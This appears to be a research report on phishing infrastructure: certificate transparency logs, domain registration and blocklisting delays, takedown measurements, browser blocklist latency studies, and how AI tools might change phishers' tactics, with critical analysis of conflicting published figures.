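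Shorter certificate lifetimes also have a benefit, because they limit how long a certificate can remain valid after its domain is gone. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.7% of certificates on newly created domains outlived their domains, and that certificate authorities had revoked only 4.3% of these. Someone who kept such a certificate and could tamper with DNS answers could still show victims a page that their browsers accept.

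The logs changed format to cope with the volume. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt's old logs cost close to seven figures a year to run. Overloaded logs limited how fast monitors could read, and some exceeded the usual 24-hour deadline for publishing an entry. The new "static" logs publish their contents as small fixed files that are easy to copy, and they add each certificate before returning its timestamp. Let's Encrypt planned to stop writing to its old logs in November 2025 and close them in February 2026.

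Static logs are an improvement for monitors that have updated their software. In *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a forum discussion that Valsorda (2026) opened in April, John Schanck wrote that static logs usually publish entries within about a minute. He added that Mozilla's system for tracking revoked certificates was struggling to keep up with several old-format logs. A phishing monitor that reads the same logs could also fall behind and receive its warnings late.

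Monitors that have not updated to read the new log format could miss some certificates. DeBlasio (2025) explained in *Discussion*, a post on behalf of Chrome's CT team, that Chrome at first required every certificate to appear in at least one old-format log, partly to give monitors time to adapt. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* no longer includes that rule. In *Static Certificate Transparency*, the search service MerkleMap said it would not support the new format. Apple still required an old-format entry in April 2026, according to Rob Stradling of the certificate authority Sectigo, so certificates that worked in Safari remained visible to older monitors, but this will last only as long as Apple keeps its rule.

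Chrome has also made the logs more complete. Since 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required authorities to log every precertificate before they issue the certificate. Previously, according to DigiCert, only certificates meant for browsers such as Chrome had to be logged. Chrome rejects unlogged certificates, so phishers gain little from them, and the rule mainly closes a gap for other software. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a new kind of certificate that an authority cannot issue without including it in a public record. In early 2027, Google plans to invite operators of existing logs to help launch these certificates publicly.

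### Clues that AI can remove

A language model can easily suggest domain names without random strings, extra hyphens or the bank's name. Such names would defeat brand matching, although Squatphish already missed more than 80% of the phishing domains in its test. They would also weaken the clues that classifiers take from domain names, but those clues were the least accurate of the three sources.

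Defenders could lose more if phishers stop reusing pages. A phisher who has a model write a new page for every domain could escape most of the screenshot matches in *PhiShark2026*. But Ji and colleagues found that models repeat themselves when phishers leave their output unedited, so a phisher would have to ask for variety. Phishers don't need AI to avoid sharing certificates, since separate ones are free.

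A phisher who uses AI to generate pages must still obtain a certificate for a new domain, and the certificate authority must still log it. The companies that sell the phisher supporting services can also still see those purchases, however varied the pages become.

But a phisher can shorten the time between the log entry and the first victim. The gap in the Northmoor example was 26 hours because the phisher waited until Tuesday to upload the page. Software could buy a domain, obtain the certificate, publish the page and send the link within an hour. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) suggests that few attackers move that quickly now, since only 7.4% of the domains it examined reached VirusTotal within a day of registration. If more attackers did, a monitor would have to act on the domain name before any crawler had seen a page.

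## How long phishing domains last

An early alert protects people only after a blocklist operator, registrar or hosting company acts on it. Lim and colleagues measured how long that took for 690,502 phishing domains from seven blocklists. The median time from registration to listing was 16.3 days for maliciously registered domains and 86 days for compromised ones. After listing, the domains stayed in the zone file for 11.5 days on average.

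### Why the means are far above the medians

The mean delay for maliciously registered domains was 206.4 days, more than twelve times the median. A small number of old domains can cause such a gap because they raise the mean but barely affect the median. If one domain in ten in Lim and colleagues' data was blocklisted 2,000 days after registration, those domains alone would account for 200 days of the mean.

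Delays also varied widely between imitated brands:

| Brand | Domains classed as compromised | Median days to listing | Mean days to listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozon | 45.7% | 1.3 | 42.9 |
| USPS | 9.9% | 1.4 | 59 |
| Facebook | 40.8% | 52.5 | 275 |
| Microsoft | 46.6% | 440.4 | 719 |

Lim and colleagues suggest that closer monitoring or cruder phishing may have helped USPS, the US postal service, and Ozon, a Russian online shop. The age of the domains could be an equally good explanation. Phishers who imitated USPS mostly bought new domains, often under the cheap .top ending, and probably used them immediately. Nearly half of the domains used against Microsoft were classed as compromised, and their original owners may have registered them years earlier.

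### Doubtful labels and figures

Ozon does not fit this explanation, because its domains reached blocklists quickly even though 45.7% of them were classed as compromised. That classification is doubtful for more than half of those domains, though, because they were under .tk, where anyone could register a name for free until early 2023 and phishers had little reason to break into someone else's website.

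This is probably because Lim and colleagues count every domain that their rules of thumb miss as compromised, including those that phishers bought. The 86-day median suggests that phishers bought many of them, since hacked websites would probably be years old. The true share of maliciously registered domains may therefore be higher than 66.1%, and closer to the three quarters that Strutt and Piscitello report.

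The rules can also mistake a hacked legitimate site, such as a Polish bakery's, for a malicious registration, because they treat a name without any English word as random-looking. Lim and colleagues checked 1,000 of the domains they had classed as malicious against the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It had no copies of 72.3%, and another 14.8% led to error pages. Archived copies showed malicious content for only 12.9%, and a legitimate but obscure site could also be missing from the archive.

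Some of the published figures conflict. The mean delay for all domains is 286.2 days, but the two groups' means and sizes imply at most about 262, so at least one of these figures is wrong or covers different domains. The share of domains with frequent changes to their DNS records is 64.3% in the summary but 21.4% in the detailed results. The medians do not depend on the DNS figure, but these inconsistencies are a reason to treat 16.3 days as approximate.

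### Domains that reach a blocklist late or never

The researchers found every domain in the study through a blocklist, so the study leaves out phishing domains that were never listed. The typical delay would be longer if those domains could be counted.

Interisle used an FBI list to estimate how many malicious domains blocklists miss. The list, published in May 2025, contained more than 332,000 domains linked to FUNNULL, which supplied hosting to criminals. Only 56.6% of them ever appeared on the blocklists that Interisle monitors. If blocklists eventually listed the same share of phishing domains, they would have caught half of all phishing domains only by the time they had listed 88% of those they ever list. But FUNNULL mainly served fake investment and gambling sites, so the rate for phishing could be quite different.

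In a smaller case, someone registered 442 .pink domains, each made of "teleg" and four random letters, and used them to phish Telegram users. The blocklists had 77 of them. Interisle found almost all the others by looking for names with the same pattern, registrar and hosting that were bought at about the same time.

Lim and colleagues also compared blocklists with each other. Four of them listed a domain a median of 2.3 to 4.4 days after APWG did, while a list called Phishunt took 930.8 days. The comparison exaggerates APWG's lead because the researchers had collected APWG's list since July 2021 and the others only since the end of May 2024. A domain that Phishunt had listed in early 2022, and still listed in 2024, would appear to be more than two years late.

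Phishers cause part of the delay after registration. Interisle describes criminals leaving domains unused for months because many security systems distrust new ones. About 2.32 million domains created in 2024 did not enter blocklists until between June and December 2025, at least five months later. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* found that domains had a median age of 60 days when VirusTotal first saw them, and that one in ten was more than 403 days old. That study covers all kinds of malicious domains, so its median is not directly comparable with 16.3 days.

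The delay after registration could also give defenders who watch registrations or certificates time to act. It was more than two weeks for half of the maliciously registered domains that Lim and colleagues studied.

### The end of free domains

Phishers can treat a domain as disposable only while replacements are cheap. Freenom, a company that ran .tk, .ml and three other country endings, gave domains away until early 2023. Lim and colleagues' counts of maliciously registered phishing domains show what followed:

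| Ending | Price | 2022 | 2023 | January–October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .tk | free until 2023 | 10,931 | 1,802 | 52 |
| .ml | free until 2023 | 8,868 | 526 | 5 |
| .top | $1 | 12,792 | 19,519 | 18,968 |
| .shop | $1 | 2,790 | 5,905 | 11,081 |
| .cn | $5 | 9,234 | 2,045 | 7,060 |
| .com | $6 | 53,795 | 42,376 | 26,949 |

The two Freenom endings lost 17,471 phishing domains from 2022 to 2023, while .top and .shop together gained 9,842. Some phishers seem to have moved to the next cheapest endings, but .com also lost phishing domains for reasons unrelated to Freenom, so other things were changing too. Lim and colleagues also describe a shift to China's .cn, but their counts for .cn peaked in 2022, when Freenom's names were still free.

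In a similar earlier case, spammers moved to other domain endings after China's .cn registry tightened its requirements and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10, according to research that Nosyk and colleagues cite.

Raising domain prices everywhere would make the increase harder for phishers to avoid, but honest buyers would pay more too. Nosyk and colleagues found that each dollar off the price was associated with 49% more phishing domains. This partly reflects the appeal of discounts to all buyers. When they compared 14,474 phishing domains with about 15,400 legitimate ones, each dollar off raised the odds that a domain was malicious by only 1.3%. Restrictions on who could register lowered those odds by about 19%.

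### Buying domains in bulk

Interisle counted 84,961,989 domains created under generic endings in 2025. By 18 May 2026, 8.5 million of them had appeared on blocklists, the 10% that Interisle reported to ICANN's board. Because some domains are listed late, Interisle projects that the figure will reach 10.1 million by the end of 2026. It then adds two unlisted domains for every three listed ones, a ratio taken from an ICANN study of domains bought in batches, which gives 16.8 million, or 20% of new domains. The 20% estimate depends on whether that ratio, measured in early 2025, holds for the whole year.

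Both figures cover malware, spam and scams as well as phishing. In CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*, Christian Dawson, who runs a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objects that they include listings with no stated type of abuse. He also argues that a blocklist entry is not enough evidence to suspend a domain. A mail filter can quickly reverse a wrong block, but a suspension cuts off every website and mailbox under the name. This is a fair objection to judging registrars by the counts, but the counts can still serve as a rough measure of criminals' demand for domains.

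Estimates of how many of these domains criminals buy in bulk depend on the definition. Lim and colleagues counted domains with similar names registered at the same time through the same registrar, and found that 7.9% of phishing domains qualified. Interisle estimates that 88% of the malicious domains registered in 2025 were bought in bulk, counting groups of at least ten blocklisted domains from one registrar with no more than ten minutes between one purchase and the next. This rule could link unrelated buyers, since the registrar Gname sold an average of almost two blocklisted domains a minute throughout the year, although Interisle notes that domains in a batch usually have similar names and hosting. A broader Interisle study, described on the Cybercrime Information Center's *Cybercrime Supply Chain Studies* (2026) page, estimates that 11 million of the 24 million domains used in cybercrime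 were registered in bulk.

Software clearly places some of these orders. On 25 November 2025, someone registered 10,848 .bond domains through one Japanese registrar in just over five hours, or about 34 a minute. (Interisle gives a rate of 106 a minute, which does not match its start and end times.) The names were all meaningless strings of letters and digits, and the registrar was selling .bond domains for about 75 cents each.

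### Free hosting

Phishers who use a free hosting platform do not need to buy a domain. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024) found more than 450,000 phishing attacks on such platforms, 24% of the total. The number fell to 202,585 in the following twelve months, largely because Google's Blogspot hosted fewer of them, and then rose to 432,990 in the year to April 2026, according to the Cybercrime Information Center. Their share of all attacks was about 10% in both years because Interisle's total also doubled. Wider data collection may account for some of the rise in both figures.

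Strutt and Piscitello attribute the recovery to other providers. Many of these platforms are meant for software developers and struggle to find disguised scripts among their customers' code. As with Freenom, one company's change seems to have cut phishing on its own service before phishing grew elsewhere.

The domain lifetimes that Lim and colleagues measured do not cover phishing pages hosted on a provider's own domain. That domain stays in the zone file for years, whatever happens to one customer's page, so the researchers removed such providers' domains before classifying the rest. How long a page lasts there depends on the provider, because a registrar that suspended the domain would also cut off thousands of honest customers.

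### How quickly domains are removed

ICANN's 2024 contract changes require registrars to act "promptly" against abuse but set no fixed deadline. The clearest measurements since then come from the DNS Research Federation, which followed about 10,000 phishing and malware reports a day from September 2024 to May 2025. The share of reports that led to removal within 24 hours rose from 13% to 20%, and the share within a week from 20% to 55%. When a phishing report led to removal, it took nine days on average. Registries carried out 64% of the removals made within 24 hours, although registrars deal directly with the domain buyers.

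Other measurements give very different answers, mostly because they count different things:

| Source | What counts as removal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | The domain leaves the zone file | 11.5 days after listing, on average |
| Nosyk and colleagues | The domain stops working, for new domains removed within a month | About an hour after listing, on average |
| DNS Research Federation | A registry or registrar disables the domain | 20% within a day, 55% within a week |
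| NetBeacon Institute | A registry, registrar, host or other party acts | 80% to 90% within 30 days |
| Interisle, .pink only | The domain leaves the zone file | 16.3% of blocklisted domains by September 2025 |

The figures for the NetBeacon Institute, which the .org registry runs, come from the DNS Research Federation's comparison of the two methods. NetBeacon allows more time and counts a domain once in 30 days, whereas the Federation counts it again each day it is reported. If a registrar suspended a domain a few hours after the fifth daily report, NetBeacon would record one success, while the Federation would record one success and four failures to meet its 24-hour limit.

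Nosyk and colleagues' figure of an hour covers only the domains that were removed quickly enough to enter their sample. They had also reported 768 of these domains to registrars, and those lasted an average of 70 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for the rest. Reporting may have made no difference because the registrars already read the same blocklists.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a phishing site has been removed. In *Measuring & Attributing Disruption* (Bunton, 2026), NetBeacon's director gives the example of a page that returns an access-denied error. The host may have suspended the account, or the site may be refusing visitors from the researcher's location. A cloaked site could likewise be counted as removed while victims still see it.

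ICANN's own enforcement reaches a small part of the problem. According to CircleID's *The Reporting Gap*, ICANN opened about 530 investigations under the new rules between April 2024 and April 2026. About 66% of those it resolved ended with a registrar or registry acting on the domain, and another 8% with some other disruption of the abuse. The investigations directly removed more than 25,000 domains, about 1% of the 2.3 million maliciously registered phishing domains that the Cybercrime Information Center counted in a single year. Changes that some registrars made after an investigation reportedly removed hundreds of thousands more.

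The rules also deal with reported domains one at a time. Several months after the 442 Telegram-phishing domains were registered, only 34 had been suspended. Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Update* reports that in January 2026, ICANN's policy body for generic domain endings began work on a rule that would require registrars to look for domains associated with an abusive one. Registrars can do this better than outsiders because they have the buyers' payment details and network addresses.

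Faster removal may not drive phishers away from a registrar. Nosyk and colleagues found almost no link between how long phishing domains lasted at a registrar and how many phishers registered there. They suggest that even a short-lived domain can collect enough passwords. But they studied only domains that disappeared within hours, so the result does not show whether phishers would care about the difference between an hour and a month.

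### Tycoon 2FA after its disruption

Seizing a phishing service's domains affects all its customers at once. Microsoft measured a 15% fall in Tycoon 2FA emails in March 2026, the month of the operation against the service. That figure understates the effect, because almost a third of the month's emails went out over three days near the start. Daily volumes were unusually low after that, and far fewer recipients could reach a working phishing page.

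The operators adapted within weeks. They moved most of their domains from Cloudflare to a range of other hosts, and from the last week of March more than 41% of their domains were under .ru. Microsoft does not explain why they chose .ru, but ICANN's abuse rules do not cover country-code domains. Microsoft calls the result a partial recovery.

Other phishing services may have taken some of Tycoon 2FA's business. At the end of 2025, Tycoon 2FA hosted more than three quarters of the phishing sites that show a CAPTCHA, a test that the visitor is human, before the fake login. By March its share had fallen to 41%, yet the number of attacks using this technique more than doubled that month. Some phishers already spread the risk by using several services. One campaign on 17 March sent 1.5 million emails that led to pages on Tycoon 2FA and two competitors.

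### Blocking at the resolver

While a domain is still in the zone file, a network can stop its own users from reaching it by using a protective DNS service. The service runs a resolver, a server that looks up domain names for users, which gives a false answer or none for names on a blocklist. This covers every program on the device, including those without browser warnings. But a resolver receives only the hostname, so it cannot block one fake page on a hacked website without blocking the whole site.

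*Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) tested what three free blocklists would have blocked on a US network for research and education. The 890 million packets of DNS answers recorded over seven days in June 2025 contained 1.79 million different names. A list of phishing and scam domains matched 27 of those names, a malware list matched 236, and a general threat list matched 2,907. Only three names were on both the phishing list and the general one.

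The small overlap suggests that a user's protection depends heavily on which list the network picks, though some disagreement is expected because the three lists have different aims. Plonka and colleagues also found a frequently visited domain that one list blocked and another deliberately allowed, and they could seldom find out why a name was on a list.

The 27 matches don't show how much phishing the list missed, because nobody knows how many phishing domains those users looked up. The lists also dated from 13 or 15 June, while the lookups ran from 19 to 25 June, so a phishing domain first listed during that week could not match, although a live service with an updated list would have blocked it. For domains as short-lived as those imitating USPS, a delay of four to twelve days could hide most of the benefit.

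### Whether AI changes the supply of addresses

Phishers did not need AI to buy domains in bulk. Simple scripts generated the 10,848 .bond names and FUNNULL's long runs of numbered domains, such as 22277.pink. Interisle relied partly on naming patterns to find related domains. A language model could make them harder to connect by giving every domain in a batch a different, plausible name. The registrar, time of purchase and hosting would still link them, unless the phisher also varied those.

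AI agents could also get around limits that work only because evading them is tedious. About half of the prices in Nosyk and colleagues' data came with conditions, and 4,423 discounts applied to only one domain. An agent that can fill in forms could open a new account for each discount, even at a registrar without an API. That would make registrars' checks on their customers more important. Nosyk and colleagues found 70% fewer phishing domains where registrars validated an email address or phone number before the sale, but only six of the 31 registrars they tested confirmed that a phone number worked. Two blocked names such as facebook-login-page, and none blocked a random string.

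Free hosting platforms with their own AI site builders let a phisher get a page and its address from one company in one step. That company may also be the best placed to stop the site before anyone visits, because it sees the account, the request and the finished page, and no registrar sees all three.

Phishers who buy domains instead already pay low prices. Nearly half of the phishing domains that Nosyk and colleagues studied were available for $2 or less. A promotion that cuts the price from $2 to 75 cents saves a phisher $1.25 per site, which is hundreds of times the cost of the cheapest working AI-made page.

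## How fast and how completely blocklists respond

Lim and colleagues measured their median of 16.3 days from a domain's registration rather than from its first victim. To measure the delay that harms people, some researchers publish harmless copies of phishing pages, report them and time how long browsers take to show warnings. Others study real victims' visits and work out how many came before the site was blocklisted. Much of this research comes from Adam Oest and colleagues at Arizona State University, working with PayPal.

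### Reporting harmless copies

Researchers who publish their own test phishing pages know exactly when each page went live, how it was cloaked and who received a report about it. Oest, Safaei and colleagues used this method in mid-2018 for *PhishFarm* (2019). With PayPal's permission, they published 2,380 imitations of its pages, each on a new .com domain. Each site used one of six filters, based on real phishing kits, to control which visitors saw the fake login page. They reported batches of sites to ten anti-phishing organisations, then checked whether and when the major browsers blocked them.

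Simple cloaking, such as filtering visitors by location or device type, cut a phishing site's chance of being blocklisted by more than 55% on average. Blocklists also did not work as intended in the mobile versions of Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Both problems became less severe after the researchers reported their findings to the companies concerned.

Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, ran similar tests from 2020 to 2023. In May 2020 they reported 315 planted sites to Google Safe Browsing. Over seven days, desktop Chrome blocked 310 of them, including 173 of the 175 cloaked ones, but Chrome on phones blocked only 35 of those 175. By April 2023, phones and desktops blocked equal numbers of sites. The 55% penalty from 2018 is therefore out of date, at least for simple cloaking on reported sites.

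Most of these sites ended up on the blocklist. In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) measured how quickly three blocklists respond: Google Safe Browsing, Microsoft SmartScreen (used by Edge and Internet Explorer) and the one in the Opera browser. To find evasion techniques that worked for real criminals, they collected live phishing sites aimed at PayPal, reported the unlisted ones, and examined those that were still unlisted two hours later. They then built the same techniques into 2,862 harmless sites, which they published in six rounds over nine months.

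The blocklists took as little as 55 minutes on average to list simple pages. With common evasion techniques, the average rose to as much as 2 hours 58 minutes, and the sites were up to 19% less likely to be listed at all. A link-shortening service, which hides the destination behind a short address, alone caused a delay. Some scripts that responded to the visitor's behaviour kept pages off the blocklists entirely.

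Blocklists took up to 1 hour 20 minutes longer to list evasive sites than simple ones, even on domains where an earlier phishing site had been listed. This delay helps phishers spread the price of a domain over several attacks.

A normal report contains only a web address, which may not be enough for the blocklist operator's crawler to get past cloaking. Oest and colleagues found that reports with evidence attached, such as a screenshot, could speed up the listing of evasive sites. They also noticed a drop in listings during the study, apparently caused by a failure in PayPal's own phishing crawler, which PayPal then fixed. Without repeated tests, a fault like that could go unnoticed for a long time. APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* proposes running such tests permanently, partly because evasion techniques that only a few gangs use today can spread quickly.

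Tests with planted sites usually measure the delay from when the researchers report the site, so the 55 minutes is the time a blocklist operator needs to check a site it already knows about. For a real phishing site, the delay also includes the time before anyone notices it.

### Following real victims

Oest and colleagues could observe the whole delay in the study described earlier, which used a financial company's web logs. They recorded 4.8 million events from visitors whose browsers carried an identifier from an earlier visit to the company's real site, which let the company link the visitors to accounts. The timeline below shows an average attack between October 2018 and September 2019.

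| Time relative to the first victim's visit | Event |
|---|---|
| 58 minutes before | First visit by a non-victim, probably the phisher testing the page |
| 0 | First victim visits |
| 8 hours 44 minutes after | The site first appears in a phishing feed |
| About 15 hours 45 minutes after | Browser warnings have their greatest effect |
| 21 hours 10 minutes after | Last victim visits |

The "detection" in this timeline is the site's first appearance in APWG's feed or the company's own, and browser warnings came later. About 62% of the victims had already visited by the time of detection. (*Sunrise to Sunset* gives 62.73% before detection and 37.73% after it, which add up to slightly more than 100%, so one of the figures is probably a slip.)

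Later papers often give a higher share. Pourmohamad and colleagues write that 75% of victims reach a phishing page before blocklists block it, citing *Sunrise to Sunset* and *PhishEye* (Han, Kheir and Balzarotti, 2016). *Sunrise to Sunset* gives 62%, so the 75% may come from *PhishEye*, which gives a narrower view because it monitored phishing kits that attackers had installed on a decoy server. Both figures could also be roughly right, because some victims arrive after the site appears in a feed but before the first effective warning.

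To estimate how quickly warnings took effect, Oest and colleagues compared victims whose browsers had built-in protection to all victims, before and after detection. Phishing pages were 72% as effective one hour after detection as before it, 44% as effective after two hours, and less than 10% as effective from the seventh hour on. Warnings therefore worked well once they reached people, but most victims visited too early to see one. About 8% of the identified visitors used Samsung's browser, which had no phishing protection that the researchers knew of, so these visitors would not have seen even an instant warning.

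These measurements give a value for F(L), the share of visitors who arrive before the block, in the model of a single phishing site. The example there used 0.15, but the measured share was about 0.62 at detection and higher by the time warnings appeared. At 0.62, the example's $20 site would have made $42 instead of losing $5. To make a $2 site unprofitable, defenders would have needed to block it within about 17 minutes of the first victim's visit, assuming victims arrived at an even rate before detection.

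The study also gives a minimum for p, the share of visitors who hand over usable credentials, which the illustration set at 5%. At least 7.42% of the identified visitors later suffered a fraudulent transaction. The fraud came an average of 5.19 days after the visit, although some phishers acted within an hour. A bank that sees these visits in its logs therefore often has time to secure the account, even when the warning came too late. The company secured tens of thousands of accounts this way during the study.

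Customer reports of phishing emails would not have closed the gap, because the first report came an average of 9.62 hours after the first email, when the average site had already appeared in a feed. Oest and colleagues suggest that email providers share the abusive links they detect, since providers see the messages much earlier.

These figures cover only one company, and only phishing pages that loaded something from its website or sent victims back to it. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that most phishing sites do not rely on files hosted by the company they imitate. The data are also about seven years old, and browsers have since changed how they check addresses.

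### A few campaigns with most of the victims

The average attack is a poor guide to the largest ones. When Oest and colleagues grouped the addresses by domain, the largest 10% of campaigns accounted for 89.13% of the visits by identified customers. The largest campaign received 145,306 of these visits over 259 days, on a single legitimate domain that the phishers had broken into. The average campaign lasted 13.55 days, compared with 21 hours for the average attack.

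The researchers reported the large campaigns by hand, but the phishers had often moved to new subdomains or paths by the time blocklists added the original addresses. In eight of the twenty largest campaigns, the site created a separate path for each visitor's IP address, so a crawler that later followed a victim's link would find nothing. Some sites also showed unwanted visitors a false notice that the domain had been suspended, which could make an investigator think someone had already dealt with the site.

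### Sites that disappear within hours

Lee and colleagues measured how long phishing sites stay up after detection, across a much wider range of brands. They took 286,237 addresses from APWG's feed over five months and visited each one every 30 minutes until it failed to respond three times in a row. The median site lasted 5.46 hours after APWG listed it, and the mean was 54 hours. The median was 1.76 hours for imitations of USPS and 8.68 hours for imitations of Facebook.

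These lifetimes leave out the period before APWG's listing. *Sunrise to Sunset* found that this period lasted almost nine hours from the first victim's arrival and that most victims arrived during it, although Lee and colleagues cite the study when calling the period minimal.

The crawler may also have counted as gone some cloaked sites that victims could still see. About 3% of the sites started responding again after three consecutive failures.

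Google Safe Browsing listed only 18.41% of the sites, but this figure is probably too low for two reasons. Lee and colleagues checked Google's downloadable list rather than the live check that Chrome now uses, and the two may give different results. Their sample also came entirely from APWG's feed, which they say Google could not access, so it excluded any site that only Google had found. Google's downloadable list had about 10.2 million entries during the same period, although these may include threats other than phishing.

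Google took a median of 5.80 hours and a mean of 108.73 hours to list a site. Reportedly, 83.93% of sites were down before Google listed them, but the definition of this figure varies. In some places it refers to all phishing sites, in others to the sites that Google listed, and in one place to the sites that disappeared before the mean listing time. The last version is much weaker, because a few very slow listings can raise the mean. Slightly more than half of the sites were gone by the median listing time.

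The published averages also conflict. Sites that Google listed lasted a mean of 55.89 hours and the others 35.96 hours, which implies an overall mean of about 40 hours, not the published 54. The broad conclusion holds despite these problems, because many sites disappeared within a few hours and Google often took about that long to list one.

Lee and colleagues also report that sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times lasted a median of 17 days, while those that changed once lasted 1.93 hours. They conclude that changing a page helps it evade detection. But with one visit every 30 minutes, a site must stay online for at least 50 hours to show 100 changes. Long-lived sites would therefore show more changes even if the changes gave them no protection.

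### Sites that nobody reports

Browsers can also look for phishing pages themselves. Chrome periodically downloads two machine-learning models, one that examines a page's text, address and structure, and one that examines its appearance. If either model's score passes a threshold, Chrome sends the page's address and details to Google, which decides whether to add the site to the blocklist. Adding it would protect everyone else who uses the list. This could solve the problem of finding new sites, because an early visitor's browser would report them. It should also help against cloaking, since the browser examines the same page the victim sees.

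Chrome's phishing detection barely worked in 2020. Pourmohamad and colleagues tested an early version of its models on 300 known phishing sites. Chrome did not examine 34% of the pages, and it recognised only 14% of the others, or about 9% of the total. Phishers could also avoid the check by filling a page with so many elements that Chrome could not read it within its half-second limit.

The researchers then published 175 harmless sites and opened them in Chrome without reporting any, and Google listed one. Google had claimed that its live check, then available only to users who switched on extra protection, improved detection of new phishing sites by 30%. Google listed one of the 70 unreported sites that the researchers opened with the live check on.

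By April 2023, after Google had added the model that examines appearance, the results were better:

| Planted sites that nobody reported | Sites | Blocked within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Login page, no cloaking, standard protection | 70 | 34 |
| Login page, no cloaking, Enhanced protection | 35 | 23 |
| Login page, cloaking | 70 | 4 |
| No login form on the first page | 70 | 0 |

Chrome blocked none of the sites in the first 30 minutes and about 10% of the uncloaked login pages in the first hour. Over seven days it blocked 57 of those 105 pages, or 54%. (Pourmohamad and colleagues give 51%, which matches only one of the three groups.) Chrome blocked none of the pages that put another step, such as a QR code, before the login. This gap is serious because a phisher can easily add such a step.

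These results are more than three years old and predate Google's 2024 switch to live checks in Chrome's standard protection. Live checks would have helped the victims in *Sunrise to Sunset* who arrived soon after detection, but not the 62% who arrived before detection.

Google's reason for the switch was that most unsafe sites existed for less than ten minutes. That figure and the median of 5.46 hours in *7 Days Later* cover different sites, so they don't necessarily conflict. Google's figure includes other kinds of harmful site, and a site that exists for ten minutes may never reach APWG's feed. If most phishing sites did last only ten minutes, Google would have to find a site almost immediately for a blocklist to protect anyone.

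### The claim that Google missed 84%

In early 2026, a report by Norn Labs, a young security company, led to headlines that Google Safe Browsing misses 84% of phishing sites. The company collected suspicious addresses from public threat feeds and confirmed by hand that 254 were phishing. Google had not listed about 213 of those 254 when the company scanned them.

Norn Labs also offers its own phishing detector, a free Chrome extension called Muninn. Its automatic scan recognised 238 of the 254 phishing sites, but it also flagged six of the nine legitimate sites in the collection. A more thorough scan flagged all 254 phishing sites and all nine legitimate ones, the same result as a program that called every site phishing. jdup7 (2026) replied to critics on the company's behalf in *Google Safe Browsing missed 84% of confirmed phishing sites*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, saying that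 the nine sites were unusually hard to classify because people had submitted them as suspicious. That is a reasonable point, but it also means that these sites cannot show how Muninn behaves in ordinary browsing.

The timing of Norn Labs' scans matters more than the small sample, which many critics objected to. With 254 randomly chosen sites, the figure would be accurate to within about five percentage points. But Norn Labs counted a site as missed if Google had not listed it at the time of the scan, even if Google listed it an hour later. jdup7 acknowledged that the share of sites Google lists is probably close to zero when an attack starts and then rises. The same blocklist could therefore score 5% or 50%, depending on how soon after launch the scan takes place.

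The claim also changed as it spread. A web article, *Security Alert*, states that Google missed 1,008 of 1,200 phishing sites, but the Norn Labs figure rests on 254 sites. The larger sample makes the claim look stronger. Since 1,008 is exactly 84% of 1,200, somebody may have calculated it from the percentage.

The 84% is close to the result in *7 Days Later*, which found that Google failed to list 81.59% of the sites it studied. This agreement does not make either figure more reliable, because *7 Days Later* counted a site as listed if Google added it at any point during the study. The study also drew its sites from a feed, so both figures leave out sites that only Google had found.

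### Which share a figure describes

A claim about how many phishing sites a blocklist catches can describe coverage when the site is found, coverage after a week, or the share of victims whom the blocklist protects. The available measurements differ widely:

| What the figure describes | Sites and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Listed when found | 254 sites from public feeds, early 2026 (jdup7) | About 16% |
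| Blocked within a week, nobody reported them | 105 uncloaked planted login pages, 2023 (Pourmohamad and colleagues) | 54% |
| Blocked within a week, researchers reported them | 315 planted sites, 2020, desktop Chrome (Pourmohamad and colleagues) | 98% |
| Victims who came after detection | One company's customers, 2018–2019 (Oest and colleagues) | About 38% |

If a blocklist added every phishing site exactly 24 hours after the site's first victim, its coverage would be zero when the sites were found and 100% after a week. But if each attack followed the average timeline from *Sunrise to Sunset*, the list would protect nobody, because the last victim would have visited about three hours before the site was listed.

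Tests with planted sites tend to make a blocklist look more effective than it is, because the researchers keep their pages online for the whole week and count a listing on day six as a success. Half of the real sites in *7 Days Later* were gone within six hours of APWG's listing, so a block on day six would have protected none of their victims.

Coverage also counts every site equally, however many victims it has. Suppose 100 phishing sites have 1,000 victims, 891 of them on ten sites, in line with the largest campaigns' share in *Sunrise to Sunset*. A blocklist that stops only those ten sites before anyone visits has 10% coverage but protects 891 people, while one that stops only the other 90 has 90% coverage and protects 109. Google may protect somewhat more people than its low coverage suggests, because the sites it listed in *7 Days Later* lasted longer on average than the others. But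 nobody counted those sites' visitors, and a long-lived site does not always have many.

The share of victims protected is the best measure of harm, but only the imitated company, the phisher or a browser maker has the data to calculate it, so researchers usually publish coverage instead. For phishing sites it eventually finds, Google could calculate the share for Chrome by comparing how many users opened a page before it was listed with how many saw a warning.

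### Whether AI-made pages stay unlisted longer

None of these latency measurements separates AI-made pages from hand-made ones. *PhishFarm*, *PhishTime* and *Sunrise to Sunset* predate the chatbots that can write phishing pages, and Pourmohamad and colleagues planted test sites made from phishing kits. Lee and colleagues grouped sites by brand and lifetime, not by how they were made.

In the closest comparison, a 2023 experiment, Saha Roy and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between AI-made and other phishing pages. They had reported the pages themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether defenders take longer to find AI-made pages.

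A fair test would publish AI-generated and hand-made pages on similar domains, with the same cloaking, and leave some of each unreported. If half of the hand-made pages were blocklisted within a day, researchers would need about 400 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 40% for the AI-generated pages. *PhishTime* used several times that many in total, so such an experiment is feasible.

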